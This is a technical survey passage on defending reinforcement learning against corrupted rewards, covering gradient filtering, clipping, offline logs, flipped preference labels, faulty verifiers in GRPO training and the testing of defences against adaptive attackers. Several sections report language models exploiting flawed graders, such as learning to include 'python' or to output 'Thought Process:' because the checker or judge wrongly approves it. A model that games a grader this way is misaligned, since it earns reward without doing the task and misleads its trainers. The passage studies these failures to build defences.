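The filter scores gradients along one direction because simpler measures can miss coordinated outliers. False data can pull the fit towards itself and then have smaller prediction errors than the clean data. In the 2018 regression tests, Diakonikolas and colleagues designed attacks that gave false points ordinary lengths and prediction errors. Most of the simpler filters then did worse than no filter because they removed clean points and left a larger share of false ones.

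The spam classification test of SEVER used 4,137 training emails with 5,116 features. With 1% false data, SEVER's error was at most 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the other methods and 3% on clean data. The filter had to run several times because some false emails had no effect on the first fit, so they scored zero and could be detected only after the filter had removed others. With 3% false data, the worst-case error was 13.5% after two rounds of removal, and a third round reduced the error in the six hardest attacks to 7.4% or less.

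### What the filter guarantees

For a single regression, the original theorem for SEVER gives a good result with probability 9/10. That is too weak for an algorithm that may run thousands of regressions, so Zhang and colleagues proved a bound on the average error instead. Under unbounded corruption, the squared error of the predictions is of order √ε. The policy's optimality gap is then of order

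√(Aκ(W² + σW)/(1 − γ)⁴) × ε^(1/4)

The exponent of 1/4 comes from two square roots. When only the variance is bounded, filtering leaves an error of order √ε in the average gradient, compared with ε when rewards are bounded. Converting squared prediction error to policy error then introduces another square root.

The guarantee for bounded corruption is therefore stronger, which favours clipping rewards and using the unmodified algorithm when clean rewards have a known range. The proof for bounded corruption also assumes bounded clean totals, which a known range ensures.

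Both proofs depend on several conditions:

- Action values are linear in known features under every policy, not just the best one.
- The learner can start episodes from a distribution that covers what the best policy will encounter, so that κ is small.
- Mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their variance is at most σ².
- The number of actions is small.

Even when these conditions hold, the bounds are too loose to use as error estimates. With γ = 0.9, two actions, κ = 1, σ = 1, W = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on the gap are about 45 for bounded corruption and 470 for unbounded corruption, but no policy can lose more than 10. The settings in the second proof require about 14,000 iterations, each with more than two trillion episodes, to bring the remaining error down to about 1. The theorems are useful for showing how the error grows with ε and that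 the corruption term does not contain d.

A short calculation suggests that clipping can match the filter's rate under these assumptions, even without a known range for the rewards. The mean total reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which gives the designer a centre for the clip. Clipping totals at a distance B from this centre changes the clean predictions by order 1/B, which adds 1/B² to the squared error, and the false totals add about εB. The two terms are equal at B = ε^(−1/3), which gives a squared error of order ε^(2/3) and an optimality gap of order ε^(1/3). For ε = 0.01, ε^(1/3) is 0.22, compared with 0.32 for ε^(1/4).

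This comparison is between proofs, not actual performance, and the clip requires an estimate of ε, unlike the filter in the theorem. The comparison also assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1. In a neural network, the corresponding vectors can grow with the number of parameters. Filtering is most valuable in that case, because a false episode can shift the average a long way even when its total reward is ordinary.

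### Exploration without a good starting distribution

Assuming a good starting distribution avoids much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning, because finding the important states is often the main problem. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a variant that explores by keeping its past policies and adding a bonus reward for features those policies have rarely encountered.

The optimality gap is then of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. The proof requires bounded corruption and a known ε. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, d²ε^(1/7) is about 52, and reducing it to 1 would require ε = 10⁻¹⁴.

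The dependence on d comes from trying to cover every direction. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the data cover all d directions equally, each direction gets about 1/d of the total variation, so κ can be as large as d. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a better algorithm would gradually concentrate on the states that the best policy visits, but they leave its design open.

### Tests on simulated robots

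In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on six robot-control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They used neural networks, continuous actions and no special starting distribution, so the theorems did not apply. They added the filter to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which is related to natural policy gradient and limits how far one update can change the policy.

The attacker corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. For each algorithm, the researchers chose the multiplier that did the most damage, and they ran every experiment with three random seeds. Ordinary TRPO learned well on clean rewards but failed on all six tasks under the most damaging attack, which used a multiplier of 64 on every task. With or without the attack, filtered TRPO performed about as well as ordinary TRPO did on clean data.

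On Humanoid, the hardest task, ordinary TRPO coped with multipliers of 1, 2 and 4. Arithmetic helps explain why. If 1% of rewards r become −4r, the average falls to 0.99r − 0.04r = 0.95r, and the root-mean-square size of a reward rises by 7%. With a multiplier of 64, the average is 0.35r and the root-mean-square size is 6.5 times the original, so the signal is weaker and the noise is much greater. At 100 the average changes sign. In a separate demonstration with that multiplier, the simulated Half-Cheetah robot learned to run backwards with ordinary TRPO but still ran forwards with the filtered version.

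The filter detected more of the false data as the multiplier increased. Ordinary TRPO could tolerate the mild corruption that the filter missed more often.

The filter used in the experiments differs from the one in the theorem. It removes a fixed share of the data in each of four rounds, and the designer must supply an upper limit on ε. With the limit set at 1%, it removes 2% of the data in total, or 500 of the 25,000 time steps in a batch. It scores individual steps rather than whole episodes. The algorithm then uses the remaining steps for all its other calculations, including updating a second network that predicts values, so it needs to filter only once per iteration.

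The results show that filtering can work with neural networks, but not that clipping would have failed. Clipping rewards at four times their normal size would have reduced the strongest attack to roughly the one that ordinary TRPO withstood on Humanoid. The attacker also had only one setting to adjust and, unlike the attackers in the SEVER tests, did not try to hide false gradients among clean ones.

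### How much better a learner could do

The general lower bound of ε/(2(1 − γ)) is far below ε^(1/4), so Zhang and colleagues left open what the best possible guarantee is. For unbounded rewards, no learner can close this gap entirely. In the earlier example of environments A and B, 1% corruption hid whether an action's mean reward was 0 or 0.1. If a second action always gives 0.05, the learner cannot tell which action is better, and choosing the wrong one lowers the mean reward by 0.05. The loss is therefore at least of order σ√ε, and it remains open whether a policy gradient method can improve the guarantee from ε^(1/4) to √ε.

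The table-based methods of Maity and Mitra already have errors of order √ε in their learned values. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity, 2025) studies temporal difference (TD) learning with linear features under Huber contamination. An adversary can make ordinary TD learning converge to any value function it chooses, while a robust version matches the accuracy of ordinary TD learning on clean data up to a term of order ε. The robust algorithm estimates the value of one fixed policy, but a policy gradient method also has to improve the policy, so the result does not settle the question.

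Later work gives stronger guarantees for bounded corruption. For tabular problems, Wei and colleagues proved a regret of √T + C against a weak adversary, which is an average loss of order ε per episode when C = εT. In linear environments, their efficient algorithm has a regret of √((1 + C)T), or a loss of order √ε per episode. A second algorithm achieves order ε but takes too long to run. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* extends the additive form of the bound to nonlinear models.

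A learner that must explore may be unable to avoid the dependence on d. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves that regret in linear problems is at least of order HdC, or Hdε per episode when C = εT. Natural policy gradient avoids the factor d only because it starts from a distribution that already covers the right states.

### The cost of filtering a large network

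The filter's matrix has one row per observation and one column per parameter. With 25,000 time steps and a network of 100,000 parameters, it contains 2.5 billion numbers and takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. With a billion parameters, it would take up 100 terabytes. The filter also has to recompute the direction of greatest variance in every round.

*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) addresses the storage problem by processing data as a stream. The computation may be harder to reduce. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) describes datasets on which the direction of greatest variance can be computed from any sufficiently strong robust average with little extra work, so a strong defence on such data cannot take much less computation than finding that direction.

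When the data come from many machines, a server can filter by machine instead of by step. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2021) does this for policy gradients. Each machine sends one gradient, and the server averages only those that pass two filtering rules. The server has far fewer vectors to compare, but as with federated Q-learning, the defence works only if the corruption is confined to a few machines.

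### Other policy gradient methods

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether similar filters would work for other algorithms, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) studies extreme gradients, which are a problem for PPO even without an adversary. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a robust gradient estimate for environments that change in response to the learner's policy, as users might adapt to a recommender. Repeated retraining then settles near a stable policy, with an error of order √ε.

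Recent work on language models has focused on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method generates several answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and a fifth has a false reward of 100. The fifth answer scores 2 and the other four score between −0.51 and −0.49, so the learner can barely distinguish the best clean answer from the worst.

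*MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median and measures spread as the median distance from that median. It is meant for small groups with occasional outliers, not for an adversary. In the example, the median is 0.5 and the spread is 0.2, so the clean answers get scores from −1.5 to 1 and their ranking is clear again. But the false answer's score rises from 2 to about 500, so a robust baseline does not limit that answer's influence.

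*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) estimates the group's reference value robustly, then separately limits how much credit any one answer can receive. If one answer in a group of five had a falsely high reward, a limit of 3 would let it count for at most three times as much as the best clean answer. The learner would still favour it, because five rewards are too few to show whether an unusually high one is false or deserved.

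## Stored datasets, human labels and automatic graders

Hospitals and carmakers often train a policy on old records, because experimenting on patients or in traffic with an unfinished policy could do harm. Companies that train language models take rewards from human raters, programs that check answers, and other models that score them. The source of the rewards determines how large a false reward can be and often whether errors are random.

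### Stored datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An adversary who can read the whole dataset first can concentrate all its corruption on the rarest state–action pair. Zhang and colleagues used this attack in their offline paper to prove a lower bound of SAHε/2 on the loss per episode, for S states and A actions.

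With 1% corruption and 10 state-action pairs, the bound on the loss is 0.05 per step, and it grows in proportion to the number of pairs, SA. With 100 pairs, the adversary can rewrite every record of the rarest pair. The bound holds even when the records are spread evenly over all pairs. In linear environments, the number of features d replaces SA. Filtering can estimate one mean vector with an error that does not grow with d, but here the same dataset must provide SA separate estimates, and the adversary needs to corrupt only one.

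Real logs usually cover actions less evenly, because the policy that produced them chose some actions more often than others. Suppose a news site's log has 10,000 visits. Headline A appeared in 9,900 of them and got a click half the time, and headline B appeared in 100 and got a click every time. If the log is clean, B is far better, but if an adversary altered 1% of the records, B may never have earned a click. Zhang and colleagues use a case like this to prove that, when some actions are rare in the data, no offline learner can do well on both clean and corrupted logs unless it is told which kind it has. A learner that does well on clean logs must choose B here, and it loses 0.5 clicks per visitor if B's clicks were false. An online learner could show each headline 5,000 times, and 100 false clicks would then change B's average by only 0.02.

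If the designer knows ε, the learner can be pessimistic and subtract a penalty from the value of rarely recorded actions. Up to constants, Zhang and colleagues' penalty is H√(ε/ν) for a state-action pair that makes up a share ν of the records. The penalty is 1 for headline B and 0.1 for headline A, which lowers B's score from 1 to 0 and A's from 0.5 to 0.4. The learner therefore keeps showing A, which is the wrong choice if the log is clean.

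The penalty is used with a regression that resists outliers, so false rewards can be any size. When the data cover every feature direction, the regression needs no penalty, and the remaining error scales with d and ε as the lower bound does, but scales worse with H. Zhang and colleagues compared their penalty with the margin used by Lykouris and colleagues in a simulation with a million records, three features and 1% corruption. The Lykouris margin was tighter when the data covered all directions well, but it grew rapidly as one direction became rare. Zhang and colleagues did not have a version for neural networks.

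When total corruption is bounded, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* presents a method that gives less weight to uncertain records. In linear environments, total corruption C over n episodes adds an error of order dC/n, which matches the lower bound. This error approaches zero as the dataset grows if C stays fixed, but is again of order dε if C grows as εn.

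### Rewards for language models

| Reward | Possible values | What a limit on corruption must count | Effect of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Which of two answers is better | Flipped labels | None |
| Pass/fail check | 0 or 1 | Wrong passes and wrong failures, and which answers get them | None |
| Score from a learned reward model | Often any number | False scores, and their size unless they are clipped | Limits outliers |

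Clipping is effective when rewards have a known range. Preference labels and pass/fail checks already have one, so a false value looks the same as a true one. A learned reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, may have no fixed range for its scores, and an unusual input can produce an extreme score.

### A budget of flipped preferences

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an adversary that can flip at most C preference labels over T episodes. After each episode, a rater compares what the learner did with a fixed reference episode. The adversary sees the true label before deciding whether to flip it. The learner knows C but gets only one label per episode, so it cannot repeat a question and take a majority vote.

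Ni and Lai judge a policy by its average reward in the worst fraction α of episodes, which matters where rare disasters are the main concern. For d features and known transition probabilities, the leading terms of the regret are

(d/g)√(T/α) + dC/(gα)

When α = 1, this is regret in ordinary expected reward. When α = 0.2, the first term is 2.2 times as large and the second is five times as large, because the flips can distort the learner's view of exactly the episodes that make up the worst fifth.

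The constant g is the smallest slope of the curve that converts a difference in reward into a preference probability. It enters the bound because a flip changes a label by a fixed amount but can change the inferred reward by much more. In the usual logistic model, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer an answer half the time, flipping 1% of the labels changes the inferred difference by 0.04. If they prefer it 99% of the time, the same number of flips lowers that rate to 98% and changes the inferred difference by 0.70.

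The learner limits this effect with the same uncertainty weighting that protects linear bandits. In Ni and Lai's simulations, with 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and α = 0.2, its mean regret under four attacks was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a robust learner without the weights. A learner that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than either, but its error margins were no longer valid. With 80 flips, they excluded the true reward parameters in all ten trials.

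The guarantee depends on a total corruption budget, C. If 1% of labels are false regardless of how many are collected, then C = 0.01T, and with d = 10, g = 0.1 and α = 1 the second term is about T. This allows a loss of about 1 per episode when rewards are themselves of order 1, so the bound is uninformative.

### Graders that err at random

Many language models now learn mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key or runs its code against tests. These checks are sometimes wrong. A program may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and faulty code may pass a short list of tests.

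Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse errors that strike at random. If a check passes a share FPR of wrong answers and a share TPR of right ones, the useful signal is

J = TPR − FPR

A check that passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, only the difference between these two pass rates matters. In the theory, training reaches the same final accuracy for any positive J, but more slowly when J is small. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. The result assumes unlimited training and a model that already answers correctly some of the time.

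Grader errors can noticeably reduce accuracy in finite training runs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports Rad and colleagues' results on Python problems. With J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors failed correct solutions and 14.6% when most passed incorrect ones, against 20.8% with a clean check. The theory is also incomplete. In another study in the survey, one model reached 72% on a mathematics test when 40% of questions had their rewards flipped, against 76% with clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped (J = 0.4).

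The effect of reward errors depends on whether they affect single answers or whole groups of answers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 programming problems and tested it on 90 others. When they flipped all the rewards in a group together with a probability of up to 20%, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 0.890 reached with clean rewards. It fell by about 2 points at 30% and substantially at 40% and above. The uncertainty is larger than the small differences. At 20%, the interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

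Flipping a whole group reverses every answer's advantage, the amount by which training favours or disfavours it. At a flip rate of 10%, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the clean one, so the answers keep their relative order within the group. Flipping single answers mixes up that order. At this rate, the best score was 0.864 with single flips and 0.891 with group flips, against 0.900 on clean rewards, though the single-flip score comes from only two runs.

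If the designer knows the error rates, a simple formula removes the bias. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces the observed reward R with

(R − FPR)/J

For the check with J = 0.7, a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0. Gupta and Joshi point out that the correction has to come after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. With artificial errors of 10% and 20%, training on corrected rewards stayed close to training on clean rewards.

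### Errors that training amplifies

Real checkers rarely err at random. A program that wrongly rejects a correct answer because of its notation will reject that notation every time. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) therefore argues that corrections need to account for the pattern of errors as well as their rate. The worst pattern is one in which the checker accepts wrong answers that the model can learn to produce.

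Suppose a grader passes any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of the model's answers contain it. If each update raises the odds of the phrase by 5%, it appears in 57% of answers after 100 updates and in over 99% after 200. The corruption fraction grows without an outside attacker, so a defence designed for a fixed small ε fails. Clipping has no effect because every false reward is 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer.

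In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because it gave too little advantage over ordinary answers.

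Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses, even when no one has planted them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to approve. In another study, five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, and most of those five ended up producing empty answers.

A better judge helps more than robust averaging here. In the second study, retraining the judge to reject inputs that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses previously seen on two datasets. A fresh search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Occasional use of a trusted checker also helps, but in the "python" experiments it had to grade every second training step to prevent collapse. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against such errors during training, each on one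 task or a few models.

### Wrong answer keys

An error in a stored answer key affects every answer to that question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that models can learn from entirely wrong keys. The keys were a model's own supposedly wrong answers, but 16.4% of them were correct or could not be ruled out as correct. Zhu and Kang removed these and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than with clean keys, and no better than when it was rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly.

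Wrong answer keys do more damage than random flips when they reward mistakes the model already tends to make. The model earned 149% more reward on these wrong keys than on the clean ones. With half of the keys wrong, none of the improved algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried, including a correction for known error rates, did better than ordinary GRPO.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original version gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

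Some earlier reports of robustness may also be due to the choice of model. According to Gupta and Joshi, purely random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test by 21 points, while true rewards raised it by 29. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about why. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

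### Scores without a fixed range

With a learned reward model, the size of a false score can also matter, because it affects the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to calculate every advantage in the group. Suppose a model gives eight answers to one question. Four good answers score 1, three bad ones score 0, and a fourth bad one gets a false score.

| False score | Advantage of the false answer | Advantage of a good answer | Advantage of a bad answer | Good minus bad |
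|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 | −0.377 | −0.380 | 0.003 |

With a false score of 1,000, the mean is 125.5 and the standard deviation about 330.5. The false answer's advantage is 874.5/330.5 = 2.65, which is about as high as it can get, since no score can push it above √7 ≈ 2.65. (Programs that divide by seven instead of eight in the variance get 2.47.) Normalising limits the outlier's influence, but it nearly erases the difference between the other answers. The good ones now have a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely, almost as much as the bad ones. If the designer knows that uncorrupted scores lie between 0 and 1, clipping to that range turns the last row into the first.

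If 1% of scores are false and the errors are random, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain at least one false score. The model learns almost nothing about the clean answers in those groups, but the pushes towards falsely scored answers largely cancel over many groups because they have no consistent direction. If an adversary attaches the false scores to answers that contain a particular phrase, every such group pushes the model towards that phrase with nearly the maximum advantage.

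The problem remains without division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), only subtracts the mean. The advantages of good and bad answers then differ by 1, as they should, but the false answer has an advantage of 874.5.

A robust baseline is not enough either. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the mean with a robust estimate but still divides by the ordinary standard deviation. If that estimate were the median, which is 1 in this example, the false answer would get an advantage of 3.02, good answers would get 0 and bad ones would get −0.003. A trimmed mean has the same limitation, and its guarantee requires roughly 340 scores at 1% corruption, far more than the eight in this example.

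*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* tests these repairs on 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers, adding a large amount to one score in each group. When the addition was 16 standard deviations of all the scores, ordinary normalisation kept 3.6% of the contrast between clean answers. A robust centre kept 3.5%, and limiting each score's distance from that centre kept 52%. Adding only four standard deviations still reduced the contrast to 14.5% under ordinary normalisation. Scores within a group typically varied only a seventh as much as scores overall, so a limit based on the overall spread can miss a score that is extreme for its group.

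The full method also improved average accuracy in all 20 comparisons on mathematics tests, with no false scores added. But it changes a second part of the algorithm as well as the reward. In the setting where the researchers separated the two changes, the reward change alone accounted for 1 point of a 4-point gain.

Evidence for median baselines comes mainly from tests of chance variation in small groups. In *MC-GRPO*, which used uncorrupted rewards, a median baseline raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 78.9% to 83.5% when each update used two answers, but only from 84.5% to 84.6% with eight. The method also divides by the scores' median distance from their median. If a check gives only 0 or 1 and the group has an odd number of answers, more than half of the answers share the median score, so this distance is 0. The result then depends on a small constant in the denominator,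 and a designer needs another measure of spread.

Normalisation can magnify a binary error as much as an extreme score. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker passes one of them, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s. The falsely passed answer again has an advantage of 2.65, and the others have −0.38. Clipping leaves these values unchanged, and limiting distances from a robust centre still permits an advantage of up to √8, or 2.83. Groups without a false pass have eight equal rewards and produce no update. So if the model never answers a question correctly, everything it learns from the reward on that question comes from the checker's mistakes.

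## Testing a defence

A proof covers only the algorithm and the adversary it describes. The program a designer runs often has hand-tuned constants or a neural network in place of a table, and its settings may depend on a wrong guess about ε. The designer can test how such a program behaves under simulated corruption by taking an environment with known clean rewards, showing the learner altered ones, and scoring the learner by the clean rewards it earns.

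*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes a checklist for similar tests of defences that protect image classifiers against slightly altered pictures. Other researchers had quickly broken most such defences, largely because the original tests were too weak. One recommendation is to strengthen the attack until the defence fails. In reinforcement learning, no defence can work if an adversary controls every reward, so a learner's success under that attack suggests a fault in the test.

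### Clean rewards first

The first run has no corruption, but the defence is on and set for the threat it is meant to withstand. Comparing this learner with an undefended one shows how much the defence reduces performance when nobody attacks.

Widening the margins can greatly increase regret when the rewards are not corrupted. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) tested five-armed bandits over 500 rounds, with mean rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167. On clean rewards, ordinary Thompson sampling had a regret of 8.9. A robust version had a regret of 84.1 with its margin set for the total corruption expected at ε = 10%, and 49.3 with the formula recommended for an unknown total. Tuning the assumed total down to 0.5 reduced the regret to 10.5, but a margin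 that small gave almost no protection in the later attacks.

A trimmed mean can fail on clean data when an arm has few rewards. In the same study, a UCB method with a trimmed mean had a regret of 79.3 on clean data. Trimming an arm's only reward left nothing to average, so the program returned 0 and could neglect the arm after one try. A corrected version had a regret of 9.2, but a version that only narrowed the margin reached 9.3, so the false zero may not fully explain the high regret.

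For clipping, the clean run shows whether the limits cut off rare, large rewards that determine which action is best.

Filters can also fail without an attack, because the variance threshold at which they stop may be too low for a small sample (Anderson and Phillips, 2025, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*). For clean vectors with variance 1 in every direction and an assumed corruption of 10%, a common formula sets the threshold at 1.69. With 500 vectors in 500 dimensions, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about 4, so the filter keeps removing clean vectors until few are left. In a test with 10% false vectors, the filter's error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary mean. Adjusting the threshold for the sample size reduced the error to 1.1, about the same as the error from averaging only the clean vectors.

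This matters for policy gradients because a network often has more parameters than a batch has steps. The filter Zhang and colleagues used in their robot tests avoids the problem by removing a fixed share of the data.

### Raising the corrupted fraction

A defence set for ε = 1% should also be tested at 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The designer's guess at ε may be wrong, and defences differ in how they fail when the true value is higher.

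With a fixed clip, the error grows in proportion to the corrupted fraction. A trimmed mean instead fails suddenly once false rewards control a cut-off. In the earlier example with 10,000 rewards, this required corrupting at least 4.7% of them, so a test that stopped at 2% would miss the failure.

If the total corruption exceeds the limit that the widened margins assume, the learner can permanently abandon the best action, but a short run may not show much loss. Repeating the test with twice as many episodes helps to reveal this failure. If the regret also doubles, the learner is probably stuck on a worse action.

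If 5% of the data is corrupted, a filter that removes 2% of the data leaves at least 3% corrupted. The tester should therefore record how much corrupted data remains as well as how much the filter catches.

### Raising the size of false rewards

Suppose action A has a mean reward of 0.05 and action B a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary alters 1% of A's rewards. The table shows how far this moves A's average when rewards are left as they are, clipped to [−10, 10], or discarded if they fall outside that range.

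| False reward | Ordinary mean | Clip | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| −5 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| −9.9 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| −100 | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 |
| −10⁸ | −1,000,000 | −0.10 | 0 |

The largest false rewards are the easiest to remove because no clean reward looks like them. The discard rule would get a perfect score on a test that used only −10⁸, but the most harmful value for this rule is just inside the cut-off. If rewards are clipped instead, a value just inside the limit does practically as much harm as any value beyond it.

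The attack can shift the clipped average by at most about 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is twice the 0.05 gap between the actions, so A now looks worse than B. If A's mean were near 10, the same attack could shift its average by 0.2, or ε times the full width of the range, which is consistent with the bound Maity and Mitra proved for clipped averages.

Smaller false rewards of −5 are still enough to put A just below B. If the adversary can also raise 1% of B's rewards, false rewards of −2.5 for A and +2.5 for B reverse the order. In normally distributed data, about 1.2% of clean rewards are at least that far from the mean, so none of the false ones would stand out. A test that lowers every action's rewards equally would not reveal this weakness, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

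To test a trimmed mean, the tester has to find the learned cut-offs and then place false rewards at or just inside them. Lugosi and Mendelson also describe an attack that adds no extreme values. The adversary lowers the highest clean rewards to a more ordinary level, so the result looks like clean data with a shorter upper tail. In environment B from the earlier example, an adversary who chooses which 1% of rewards to alter can turn nearly all the 10s into 0s. A defence that still appears to recover the mean of 0.1 must be using some other source of information.

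Filters need a similar test with false vectors of ordinary length that share a direction. Anderson and Phillips found that simple methods, such as trimming each component separately, did poorly on such clusters. Raising only the size of the false data can make a filter look better than it is, and the filter in the robot tests caught more of the false data as the attacker magnified it. Most methods that widen their margins need a limit on single rewards, and the size test shows whether the program enforces it.

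### When and where corruption falls

The same 100 false episodes in a run of 10,000 can come at the start, at regular intervals or at the end. If they all come first, half of the data is false after 200 episodes. A widened margin should keep the learner trying the best action through this period, while a trimmed mean set for 1% may fail until more clean data arrives. The tester should measure how long recovery takes. Late corruption does the most harm to running averages that favour recent rewards and to methods whose cut-offs grow with time. A fixed clip limits each false reward, but it cannot stop a running average of this kind from following a burst of false rewards.

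A filter's success depends mainly on the corrupted share of each batch. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for a single regression requires this share to stay below the filter's breakdown point. An adversary limited to corrupting 1% of all episodes across 100 batches could concentrate on 20 batches and corrupt 5% of the episodes in each. A filter that removes 2% of each batch would then leave corrupted episodes in all 20.

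An adversary can also concentrate corruption on one state–action pair. In the earlier example, 100 false rewards made up half of the rarest pair's data. With a clean mean of 0 and rewards clipped at 10, they could move the pair's average by 5, compared with 0.1 if only 1% of its data were corrupted. A trimmed mean designed for 1% corruption fails completely, and a filter can flag the pair's remaining clean records as outliers. A margin widened to account for a known total amount of corruption still covers the error, but the learner may have to visit the pair many more times.

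The tester should choose a state-action pair that is rarely visited but that the best policy needs, and record the share of rewards corrupted there as well as the share corrupted overall. The local figure is needed because guarantees such as the one Maity and Mitra give for federated Q-learning depend on the share at individual pairs.

### An adversary that knows the defence

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot infer it. For a trimmed mean, the secret can be which rewards go into the calibration half. If the program splits the data at random after the rewards arrive, false rewards fall about equally into both halves. But if it always puts every other reward into the calibration half, an attacker can corrupt only those rewards and needs only about half as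 much corruption to control a cut-off.

The simulated adversary should adapt to each defence. Against widened margins, it can use its budget to corrupt the best action's rewards until the learner stops choosing that action. Against a clip or a trimmed mean, it can set rewards at the limits, and against a filter, it can keep each false episode's score just low enough to avoid removal.

Sasnauskas and colleagues trained their attackers instead of designing them by hand. They wanted to protect a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), a neural network trained in advance on many tasks. In a new task, its parameters stay fixed and it chooses actions based on the record of its earlier actions and rewards, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. They trained the robust version, AT-DPT, together with a population of attackers, and it learned to identify the best arm from corrupted records.

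The attacker alters the reward in a random 10%, 20% or 40% of rounds. A non-adaptive attacker adds a fixed amount to each arm's reward and is penalised if the Euclidean norm of the five amounts exceeds 3. An adaptive attacker is another transformer, which reads the history before choosing each false reward. The table gives regret measured in uncorrupted rewards at 40% corruption, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns use the more harmful of two attackers, one trained against AT-DPT and the other against Thompson sampling.

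| Learner | Clean | Random shifts | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 34.1 | 106.3 | 104.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling, tuned | 10.5 | 34.5 | 104.5 | 103.6 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.2 | 101.3 | 103.9 |
| UCB with trimmed mean, modified | 15.8 | 32.0 | 88.4 | 85.1 |
| DPT | 12.1 | 37.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| AT-DPT, trained on non-adaptive attacks | 13.8 | 39.7 | 29.8 | 88.1 |
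| AT-DPT, trained on adaptive attacks | 21.3 | 41.4 | 42.6 | 37.1 |

Under random shifts, all seven learners looked similar, with both versions of AT-DPT slightly worse than the rest. Their results differed widely against trained attackers. The version of AT-DPT trained only against non-adaptive attackers did best against them, but it did no better than UCB with a trimmed mean against an adaptive one. At 10% corruption, the regret of the trimmed-mean method rose from 19.6 against a non-adaptive attacker to 67.2 against an adaptive one.

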